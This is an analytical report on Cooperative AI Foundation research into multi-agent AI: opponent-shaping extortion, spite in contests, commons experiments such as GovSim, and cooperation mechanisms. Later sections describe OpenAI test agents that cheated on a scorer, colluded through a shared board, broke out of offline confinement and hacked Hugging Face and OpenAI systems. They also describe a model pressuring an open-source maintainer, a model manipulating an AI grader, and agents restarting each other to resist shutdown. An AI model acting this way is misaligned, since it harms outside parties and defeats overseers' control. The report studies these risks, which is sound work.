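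*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to larger games and acknowledges Akbir Khan's grant from the foundation. The method, Shaper, plays many episodes in a row against an ordinary learner, which updates its strategy after each one. Shaper remembers earlier episodes and is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole series, so it can gain by giving up some reward early if this changes how the learner behaves later.

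The table gives average scores from three of their games, with the shaping agent's score first and the ordinary learner's second. The bottom row gives the scores of two ordinary learners that trained together. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma scores are per step and the others are per episode, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Coin-collecting game | Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid |
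|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd, a simpler method | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Two ordinary learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the grid game, players move around, collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and then interact. Shaper collected most of the tokens early on, especially the "defect" ones, so the learner was left with "cooperate" tokens and learned that using them brought rewards. Both sides ended up with about four times the reward that two ordinary learners got.

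In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner did worse against Shaper than it would have under mutual defection, while Shaper lost almost nothing. Khan and colleagues describe this as extortion. Results in the coin game were similar, though they warn that it is a poor test because a skilled player can take the coins before a beginner has learned anything. They checked that the learners in the grid game could still learn. The same algorithm, rewarded in training only for its own score, therefore produced shared gains in one game and exploitation in another.

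Shaping agents that use different methods can interfere with each other. When two copies of Shaper played each other in the grid game, each averaged 16.48. When Shaper played M-FOS, the scores fell to 7.32 and 5.08, close to those of ordinary learners. If rival companies adopted different shaping methods, most of the gains could disappear.

Language-model agents usually don't update their weights while they negotiate. To shape one, an opponent would have to influence what it keeps in memory or what its developer later uses as training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment provides some evidence that the first is possible. After the opening round, more than 90% of the models' revised strategies showed a visible link to the opponent's previous program. But agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, so influencing another model's strategy may be easier than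 benefiting from it.

### Spite and coercion

Some conflicts would continue even with perfect information and binding promises. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions.

The bargaining example shows how spite can prevent a deal. Suppose everyone knows that A is weak, so a fight would leave A with 30 and B with 50. Both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 30 and 50 to a fight. Suppose each side also values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself. The range of acceptable deals then shrinks to between about 37 and 43. If each side values the other's loss more than an equal gain of its own, no deal is possible. Verification can't help because B already knows A's strength.

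The foundation's grant to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk funds research on where such goals might come from. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the project tests whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal. Human writing contains plenty of revenge, so the results could affect how developers choose training data. The project applies directly to language models because it studies how training gives a model its goals.

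Rewards can also unintentionally encourage spite. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can secretly remove 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any of its own. A player rewarded according to its own score has no reason to do this, but one who wants to finish first would even give up a few points for the chance.

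His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups, have each strategy play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. This roughly halves the number of opponents each strategy meets, so the rankings are less reliable. Oesterheld thinks the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, where players have few ways to hurt each other without hurting themselves much. It could be larger for language-model agents in more complex environments, if developers reward them for beating the agents they train with.

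Sophia Hatz's project at Uppsala is about *coercive capabilities*, the abilities an AI system would use to force others to comply. Hatz aims to find practical ways to measure them and to model the risks at different levels. Some of these abilities, such as making binding promises, also support cooperation.

In the purchasing game, suppose A's agent threatens to hoard unless B's firm pays, and B's agent thinks the threat is real with probability *p*. If the threat is a bluff, A's agent will settle for mutual restraint, and B's agent will find out before it has to order. Refusing to pay then earns B's firm an average of 3 − 2*p* million, so it will pay up to 2*p* million. A more credible threat therefore lets A's firm extract more. A test that measured only whether others believe an agent's commitments would give the same score to a reliable partner and an effective blackmailer.

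A useful test would also have to record what the agent commits to and who loses by it. What a language model can commit to depends partly on the system around it, because a model that can sign enforceable contracts can make threats that a model with only a chat window can't. Tewolde says he and his colleagues are now studying whether contracts and similar tools expose weaker agents to exploitation, and whether they help agents collude against outsiders.

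## Grants and contests that test language-model agents

In 2023 the foundation tested cooperation using agents that learned to play simple video games. A year later it ran a contest in which every agent was a language model.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of small game worlds for testing agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. The 2023 contest used four of these worlds. In one, Clean Up, seven players do best as a group if each divides its time between cleaning, which benefits everyone, and collecting rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation supported the contest through its grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. The foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes.

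Each team submitted a group of agents for each game. The organisers then mixed some of these agents with bots the team had never seen. As Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest*, the team's agents were sometimes the majority ("residents") and sometimes the minority ("visitors"). An agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm as a lone visitor, but a group of them can use it up. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents.

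In the final stage, 23 teams faced 51 hidden scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier method. The winning team wrote separate rules for each of the four games instead of training a learning system. These included rules for finding the shortest path, telling teammates from strangers and staying out of the line of fire.

In a game about territory, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the land. The stranger's losses didn't affect the team's score, so this counted as good play under the contest's scoring, even though the organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence included promoting social welfare. High-scoring teams often left the strangers with low scores, and this was worst among the hand-written entries.

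Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and the contest taught them more about measuring cooperation than about building agents that cooperate. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others, so the organisers wished they had ranked teams game by game. They also wanted hidden scenarios that differed more from the public ones, and several measures of welfare instead of one.

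### Concordia: the same idea in text

The organisers had already planned a successor contest with language models. It used Concordia, software from Google DeepMind that the Cooperative AI Foundation compares to a tabletop role-playing game on its *Cooperative AI Contest* page. Each agent describes its intended action in ordinary language. A language model acting as the game master determines what happens and describes to the agents what they see. Another model turns the outcome into scores.

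Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of scenario:

- Reality Show: contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.
- Pub Coordination: friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close without warning.
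- Haggling: fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- Labor Collective Action: workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises everyone's wages if enough of them join, but each loses pay by striking.
- State Formation: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

Every agent in the contest ran on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote the code that controlled what the agent remembered and what it considered before acting, but they didn't train the model itself. Because every team used the same model, rich teams couldn't buy an advantage, and the contest compared ways of prompting one small model.

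The contest kept the resident and visitor tests from Melting Pot and again hid the final scenarios. It attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts. Twenty-five teams entered the final evaluation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), 15 of those teams beat the strongest baseline agent.

The later paper makes that result look weaker. Fifteen entries finished above a baseline called the rational agent in the overall ratings, but only five did so by a statistically significant margin. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best possible.

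Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion.

Smith and colleagues present the results as evidence that agents can't yet carry cooperative skills over to new situations. They may be right, but low scores could also have other causes. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so some teams had probably tuned their prompts too closely to those. Gemma, a small model, also sometimes produced text unrelated to the scenario.

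Using language models to judge behaviour adds another source of error. In one haggling scene, a merchant says she paid two coins apiece for some bruised apples and offers to sell them for one and a half. Selling at a loss can be sensible if the fruit will soon rot, but the model-written summary of her behaviour favourably describes her as balancing assertiveness and flexibility and doesn't mention the loss.

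The results also depended on who else was playing. In the last round, the five best entries and the baseline rational agent played each other. Taehun Cha of Korea University won with an agent that had come fourth in the previous stage. The previous leader finished last, behind the baseline.

The foundation mainly wanted to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models, and the evidence on this aim is more encouraging. The paper names Emanuel Tewolde and Akash Kundu among the participants who made notable contributions. In 2026 both worked on the studies of contracts and similarity among language models described in the previous section. They may have taken up this research anyway, but the contest at least brought them into contact with the foundation's network.

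### Contests that reward spite

In a July 2026 post, the Cooperative AI Foundation published Caspar Oesterheld's argument that ranking contestants gives them a reason to harm one another. His remedy is to split them into two groups. The post contains no experiments, but the two contests show where the argument applies.

Oesterheld expects the problem to be worst in small tournaments. If only two agents compete for first place, anything that hurts one helps the other, so the contest is zero-sum even if the game isn't. In a large field, harming a random opponent seldom improves an agent's rank. But if two front-runners recognise each other, the contest between them is again zero-sum, however many others take part.

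The last round of Concordia had six agents, each ranked against the same agents it played, so the incentive to sabotage opponents could have been strong. Smith and colleagues list selfish decisions among the common failures but don't report deliberate sabotage. The organizers could have removed the incentive by splitting the agents into two groups of three, with each agent playing only the other group and ranked only within its own. But each agent would then have met three opponents instead of five, and the rankings were already unstable.

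Publishing the scores can also undo the remedy, because an outsider could combine the two groups into one list, and contestants who cared about that list would again gain by harming their opponents. The organisers could publish only the order of finish, but readers would then not know how close the scores were.

Melting Pot had no incentive for this kind of spite, because the teams' agents played the organisers' bots, not each other. Two of the teams' agents still killed a stranger. A score that left out what happened to the stranger was enough to allow this, even with no incentive to harm it. Oesterheld's remedy removes a reason to hurt opponents but adds no reason to help them. To reward cooperation, a contest would also have to count how the other players do, as Trivedi and colleagues suggested.

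### Five agents and a lake

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is the best-known language-model experiment linked to the foundation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five agents in charge of a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch. The simulation then reveals their catches, and the agents can talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. A run lasts up to 12 months.

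With 100 tons in the lake, the five agents can catch 10 tons each, and the remaining 50 tons double to refill the lake. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 20, the 40 tons left grow to only 80. The next month, the group has to leave 50 tons to refill the lake, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each.

Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each, when all five could have caught 20 each. The greedy agent gains here if the others help the fish stock recover. If all five are greedy in the first month, they catch 20 tons each and empty the lake. They could each have caught 120 tons over a year by taking 10 tons a month.

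Piatti and colleagues also wrote two other versions of the scenario, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river, with the same underlying numbers. They ran each of the three versions five times per model, with five copies of that model in each run. The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 months for the 13 models in their main results.

| Model | Resource lasted 12 months (of 15 runs) | Average months survived |
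|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These results are for models from early 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models would do. Piatti and colleagues also looked at why the models failed. Without a group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount to catch more than 30% of the time. Models that chose sustainable amounts more often also kept the resource alive for longer. Groups that couldn't communicate overused the resource by about 22% more than groups that could.

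Many of the agents seem to have failed because they didn't foresee how their catches would affect the lake. Piatti and colleagues tried to fix this with *universalization*, the moral test of asking "what if everybody does that?" They reminded each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer. However, the reminder also told the agents the sustainable amount, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of knowing that amount.

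Groups of agents did worse when a selfish newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8 without the newcomer, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one of the more successful runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

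### Whether the foundation paid for GovSim

Piatti and colleagues name the Cooperative AI Foundation among half a dozen organisations that funded their work, but they don't say which grant the money came from or how much it was.

The foundation's grant to Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of the GovSim paper's three joint lead authors, is the one most likely to have supported the paper, but it was probably meant mainly for later work. The grant runs from 2024 to 2026, and the foundation's summary gives GovSim as an example of the test environments the project would develop. The paper first appeared in April 2024, only a few months after the first application deadline that year, so the grant can't have paid for much of the original experiment.

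That later work probably led to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study of models that write programs to play games for them. GovSim had so many other funders that it probably would have happened without the foundation, perhaps on a smaller scale, but the published record doesn't confirm this.

### Sanctions and reasoning models

Restraint in GovSim partly requires foresight, because even a selfish agent benefits if the lake lasts. A public goods game gives a selfish agent no such reason to cooperate. Suppose four agents each have 10 coins and can put them in a shared pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes all their coins, each ends up with 16. If one keeps its coins while the others contribute, it ends up with 22 and the others with 12. Each coin an agent contributes returns only 0.4 coins to it, so a selfish agent that understands the game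 will keep everything.

Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable. Suppose each of the three contributors can pay 1 coin to take 3 coins from the free-rider. If all three do so, the free-rider falls from 22 coins to 13, less than the 16 it would have earned by contributing. But punishing is itself a contribution, and each contributor can save a coin by leaving it to the other two. If one does, the free-rider keeps 16 coins and is no worse off than if it had contributed.

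In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders in repeated games of this kind. The foundation also helped fund this study, and the researchers thanked Gillian Hadfield, who now chairs its board, for discussions about sanctions. Tewolde cites a similar finding by Li and Shirado (2025) that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas.

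In GovSim, by contrast, the more capable models cooperated better. Both results make sense if the models were failing for different reasons. Better reasoning helps an agent that overfishes because it has miscalculated, but it may also help an agent discover that it can gain more by free-riding.

*CoopEval*, a 2026 paper by Tewolde and others, shows that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reason first, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Some other part of how developers train newer models may have made them less cooperative in these games.

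Researchers have also kept building on GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the original experiment using its public code. Later projects examine whether institutions such as sanctions (Dante, 2025), reputation (Ren and colleagues, 2026) and elected leaders (Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) help a group restrain itself. Zhijing Jin, another joint lead author of GovSim, co-wrote the study of elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents in a GovSim commons can change their own rules as the resource runs out.

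### Changing the rules instead of the agents

A reminder to think of others works only if an agent's owner chooses to install it, and in an open market some owners won't. In his September 2026 post, Tewolde therefore asks how a platform's designer can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that pursue only their own payoffs.

*CoopEval* compares four answers while keeping the games and the models the same:

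- Repetition: the same agents meet many times, so each can respond to how the other behaved.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners but can see how those partners behaved before.
- Mediation: agents may hand their decision to a third party, which acts according to who else has done so.
- Contracts: agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Tewolde and his colleagues proved that, among rational players, each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

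In the purchasing game, a contract between the two firms can replace the supplier's fine, with no need for the supplier to be involved. Under one such contract, a firm whose agent hoards must pay the other firm 3 million. If only one agent hoards, its firm then keeps only 2 million and the other firm gets 3 million instead of nothing, so each agent does better by not hoarding, whatever the other does.

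The comparison covered more than 50,000 decisions by six models, with cooperation scored from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). The team then modelled what would happen if owners increasingly copied the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | Score with equal numbers of each model | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with a partner's recent record | 0.321 | – |
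| Reputation, also tracing the partner's earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Giving the models extra information made the reputation mechanism less effective. Tewolde suggests that the models found it hard to turn a long history into a decision. In their written reasoning, they expressed far more uncertainty about the other players' intentions than under any other mechanism. Under a contract, by contrast, they can see directly what they will lose by each choice.

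The purchasing game also helps explain the last column. Suppose half the agents in a market always show restraint and half always hoard, and each type's share next year is proportional to its average profit this year. Without a contract, restrained agents average 1.5 million and hoarders 3 million, so the restrained share falls from a half to a third. The 3 million payment reverses these averages, so the restrained share rises to two thirds.

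This is the most hopeful result in the foundation's recent work on language models, because it suggests that competition could favour cooperation if platforms set the right rules. But customers also choose agents for their price, speed and brand, so the most profitable negotiator may not be widely adopted. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to the versions his team built. For example, the agents voted on proposed contracts and mediators but had no way to agree on how to judge each other's reputations, so a better reputation system might perform much better.

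He also proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents AI companies publish about their models. A card would describe what a mechanism needs, what its designers can prove about it, how it performed in tests and what went wrong. It could be more useful than a single score to a platform choosing between contracts and reputation.

### Grants on negotiation and measurement

The results of three other grants involving language models are less clear. One went to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, who planned a benchmark for conversations between models and people. The Concordia contest should not be counted as that benchmark, although both sat on its advisory board. Jaques and Marwa Abdulhai of Berkeley, where Levine works, were also among the co-authors of the Concordia paper. But the contest tests models mainly against other models, and the paper acknowledges the foundation's sponsorship of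 the contest without mentioning Jaques and Levine's grant.

Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan want to standardise how researchers measure cooperativeness in both language models and reinforcement-learning agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, their measures will focus on outcomes, so an agent gets credit for finding good solutions as well as for valuing others' welfare. For example, a purchasing agent that values its rival's welfare but never proposes a contract would score badly.

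That approach could catch the problem in Melting Pot, where a team's score ignored the strangers' losses. But outcomes also depend on the partner, so an honest agent that meets only hoarders will produce poor results. The grant runs until 2026, and the foundation's December 2024 list, compiled in the project's first year, includes no outputs from it.

Finale Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard aims to help people negotiate in humanitarian crises. The system will use reinforcement learning to suggest which parties to bring into a coalition over several rounds of talks, and language models to extract relevant facts from case files. The researchers plan to test it with ordinary users in invented cases, then with teams of frontline negotiators. Of all these projects, this one has the most direct plan for testing whether the research works outside a simulation. The Cooperative AI Foundation listed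 no outputs from it in July 2025, but the grant runs until 2027.

### From games to deployment

The fish, sheep and pollution versions of GovSim have the same underlying mathematics, yet models did better with the fish. Piatti and colleagues suggest that a lake is easier because it involves only one quantity, while a pasture involves both grass and sheep. Success in one game may therefore not carry over to real uses such as contracts for computer chips.

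Real agents also work under different conditions. In GovSim, five copies of one model shared a lake, with instructions that favoured neither greed nor cooperation. A purchasing agent will deal with other companies' models, under orders to get a good price. It may also have a calculator, company rules and a manager who approves large orders. Some of these differences make cooperation harder and others make it easier, so a game score could overstate or understate how well real agents would cooperate.

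The games are still useful for finding causes. Because *CoopEval* changed only the mechanism, it is reasonable to credit contracts with the improvement in those games. A company's negotiation records would be more realistic, but a firm that uses contracts may also choose better partners, which would make the effect of the contracts hard to isolate. None of these studies compares the same models' behaviour in games and in real work, which would be the most convincing evidence, though Tewolde wants to try the mechanisms in richer settings, including markets of agents.

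Results for particular models have quickly become outdated. In 2024, GPT-4o was the best at preserving the resource in GovSim. Two years later, in *CoopEval*, it was the only one of the six models that sometimes cooperated without a mechanism, and it died out when more successful models could spread. GPT-4o's behavior was a poor guide to how later models would behave in one-off dilemmas.

The methods have stayed in use longer. Concordia's resident and visitor tests come from Melting Pot, although hand-written rules for a video game don't work for a language model. Google DeepMind released a second version of the Concordia software in August 2025, and researchers were still building on GovSim in September 2026.

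A test that stays in use can come to measure something different as models improve. In 2024, many models emptied the lake in GovSim because they couldn't work out that the safe catch was half the stock. Once a model can reliably do that calculation, an empty lake is evidence about its goals. Researchers who compare GovSim scores across generations of models will therefore have to check the arithmetic separately, as Piatti and colleagues did, before they treat a higher score as a sign of greater willingness to cooperate.

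## The foundation's case from present-day AI agents

In the contests and the lake experiments, researchers set the rules and could stop the game at any time. The foundation relies mainly on its February 2025 technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and an August 2026 essay for evidence that interacting agents are dangerous outside the laboratory. The essay is about real incidents, especially the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

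### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

- Miscoordination: the agents share an objective but get in each other's way. Two agents working for Firm A both order the same part because neither knows what the other has done.
- Conflict: the agents' objectives differ, and they miss an outcome that would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. Mutual hoarding is an example.
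- Collusion: the agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as in a buyers' cartel.

Hammond and colleagues discuss coercion under the heading of conflict, but, oddly, their definition of conflict covers only threats that go wrong. If A's agent successfully extorts a payment from B's firm in return for restraint, this isn't conflict, because no other outcome would help B's firm without leaving A's firm worse off. It would count as conflict if B's firm refused to pay and both agents hoarded.

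The foundation expects miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, so more capable agents might make both worse. This is partly why the foundation gives low priority to work on agents that share a goal.

Miscoordination can still be bad in the meantime. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules, then put them on the same road. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

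The seven risk factors are conditions that can lead to any of these failures. The table gives one example of each from Hammond and colleagues.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another doesn't, and exploits it | A trading agent trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark | Simulation |
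| Network effects | Small errors spread through connected agents | A model rewrote news articles eight times, and correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% | Their own experiment |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad traits | Cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined over successive generations | Experiment |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a spiral | Two pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook | Real event, 2011 |
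| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't escape bad ones | A Soviet system existed to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the leadership was out of action | Real system, Cold War |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Moderation programs might together shift users' politics while each only tries to raise engagement | Hypothetical |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents bring new attacks and new targets | A model tried to manipulate an AI grader in 4% of cases, but never did so when told that the grader was human | Their own experiment |

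Hammond and colleagues also present 13 longer case studies. Three are historical, none of which involves a language model. In one, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. Another covers the 2010 flash crash, and researchers later concluded that trading programs made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The third is the Soviet system.

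The other ten case studies are experiments, nine of them with language models. Some prove less than they seem to. For example, the model in the last row of the table attacked its grader after the researchers had trained it on 120 made-up documents describing that kind of attack. The result shows that a model can use a trick it has read about, but not that it can invent one.

In early 2025 there was real-world evidence about simple algorithms and laboratory evidence about language models, but almost none about language-model agents at work. The foundation acknowledged this in *New Report*, its announcement of the report, which said that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged". The report was also not an outside check on the foundation's agenda, since at least seven of its 44 authors, including Conitzer, Foerster and Barfuss, had received grants from the foundation.

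### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI agents could break into software. It gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have, and they were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them instead left notes for each other in a shared internal service. They got onto the internet, and over the following days they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers.

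The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

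Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had obtained the right answers by cheating but believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

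Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to review only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, from 13 to 19 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators say they marked any important removal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the investigators to have the kind of independence that American air-crash investigators have.

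### The foundation's essay

Will Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, published his essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account and the outside investigation. He relied largely on a talk OpenAI had given three weeks earlier and warned that many details were still unclear. His outline of the attack agrees with the later accounts, but two details need correcting.

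He wrote that the agents were after the answers to their tests. OpenAI also describes looking up solutions as a main driver, but the investigators found that learning about the scorer mattered more. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the board in late May, although he wrote that the company had cleared an earlier version without detecting it. Those who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant the team's observation was.

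Anderson discusses two other incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used teams of Claude agents for espionage. By Anderson's account, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 4 August 2026 that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack on the software supply chain during a test, by pressuring the volunteer who maintained an open-source project. Copies of the model in separate test runs had also coordinated through public code repositories.

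Of the three cases, the espionage campaign was a misuse of AI directed by hackers, while in the other two the agents did something nobody had asked for. There is also much less evidence for the Mythos 5 case than for the Hugging Face attack, only a few sentences in Anderson's essay. He draws four lessons from the incidents.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

The first lesson is that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of *corrigible* agents, which accept correction or shutdown, can resist correction even if each member alone would not. Suppose, for example, that two purchasing agents each stop when told to, but each also has the job of restarting the other if it has stopped. Someone who stops them one at a time will never have both stopped, because the one still running will restart the other.

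The espionage case supports the lesson well, because the separate tasks looked harmless and the harm came from combining them. The foundation's report had described an experiment with the same pattern, in which two models working together produced insecure code in 43% of attempts, while either model alone did so in less than 3%.

The Hugging Face attack raises the harder question of whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson suggests that it did, because agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. But he adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched, so they may have been unusually willing to break rules before they met.

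Wijk and colleagues provide better evidence that the group influenced individual agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research on cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. At least one agent, however, refused to take part.

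The group also seems to have been more capable than its members. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so only the other members of a group can learn from what happens next. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. The investigators judge that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, however long it ran.

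Anderson reports a contrary result from Anthropic's experiments, in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as independent ones using the same amount of computation. He replies that searching separate pieces of code is easy to divide among agents, while a real attack rewards speed and combining discoveries. This is plausible, but a fair test would need groups and single agents to attempt the same complex attack in a closed environment with the same budget.

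### Failures that arrive together

Anderson's second lesson concerns correlated failures. Suppose a thousand firms use copies of the same purchasing agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents misbehave each day and almost never more than thirty. If one shared trigger sets off every copy, all thousand misbehave on one day in 100 and none do on the other 99. Both cases average ten failures a day, but the firms can probably cope only when the failures are independent.

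Anderson argues that AI agents which misbehave only in certain situations can be dangerous if many of them are in the same situation. Bad ideas could spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment could affect all of them directly. Much of the worry about extreme risks from AI has been about a different case, a system that holds a hidden goal and pursues it wherever it is. If Anderson is right, evidence that today's models have no such goal would do little to show that they are safe in large numbers. He recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, ideally one from a different family.

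The Hugging Face attack offers some support for both routes. The messages on the board show ideas spreading between agents. The impossible tasks, which were part of the shared environment, pushed many agents towards cheating before any of them had read a message. Agents built on at least two OpenAI models took part, an unreleased internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem wasn't confined to copies of one model. But OpenAI trained both, so the attack isn't evidence that agents from rival companies would fail together.

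It is also uncertain how easily such ideas spread under ordinary conditions. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of misaligned ideas between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. He suspects that ideas researchers invent for such experiments spread less easily than those that arise among real agents.

### Ambitious swarms

The third lesson is the most speculative. Anderson expects groups of rogue agents to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from, for three reasons:

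- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to look for help.
- Drift: if members of a group pick up new goals now and then, the ambitious ones spread further, because agents that hold them want more influence.
- Selection: when developers shut groups down, the persistent ones survive.

Anderson calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed. The agents did look for each other after getting stuck, but they were stuck on impossible tests, and passing a test is a modest goal. After OpenAI cleared the first board, agents built another. This shows that the habit was persistent, but not that the agents were ambitious. Leaving notes in a shared place is useful and takes little effort, so agents with modest goals have as much reason to do it again as ambitious ones.

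OpenAI's account gives the idea of drift a little more support than Anderson had when he wrote. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. From 13 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. These aims are broader than passing a test. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and the attack was producing nothing useful about the scorer. That decline fits the idea of drift less well, because a group with growing ambitions would have had reasons to continue.

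### Training agents to cooperate

The fourth lesson matters most to a foundation that wants AI systems to cooperate better. Anderson argues that each way of training agents together has its own risk. Agents trained to work as a team may defer to other agents too readily. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may exaggerate what they did or hide their work so that others can't claim it. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others.

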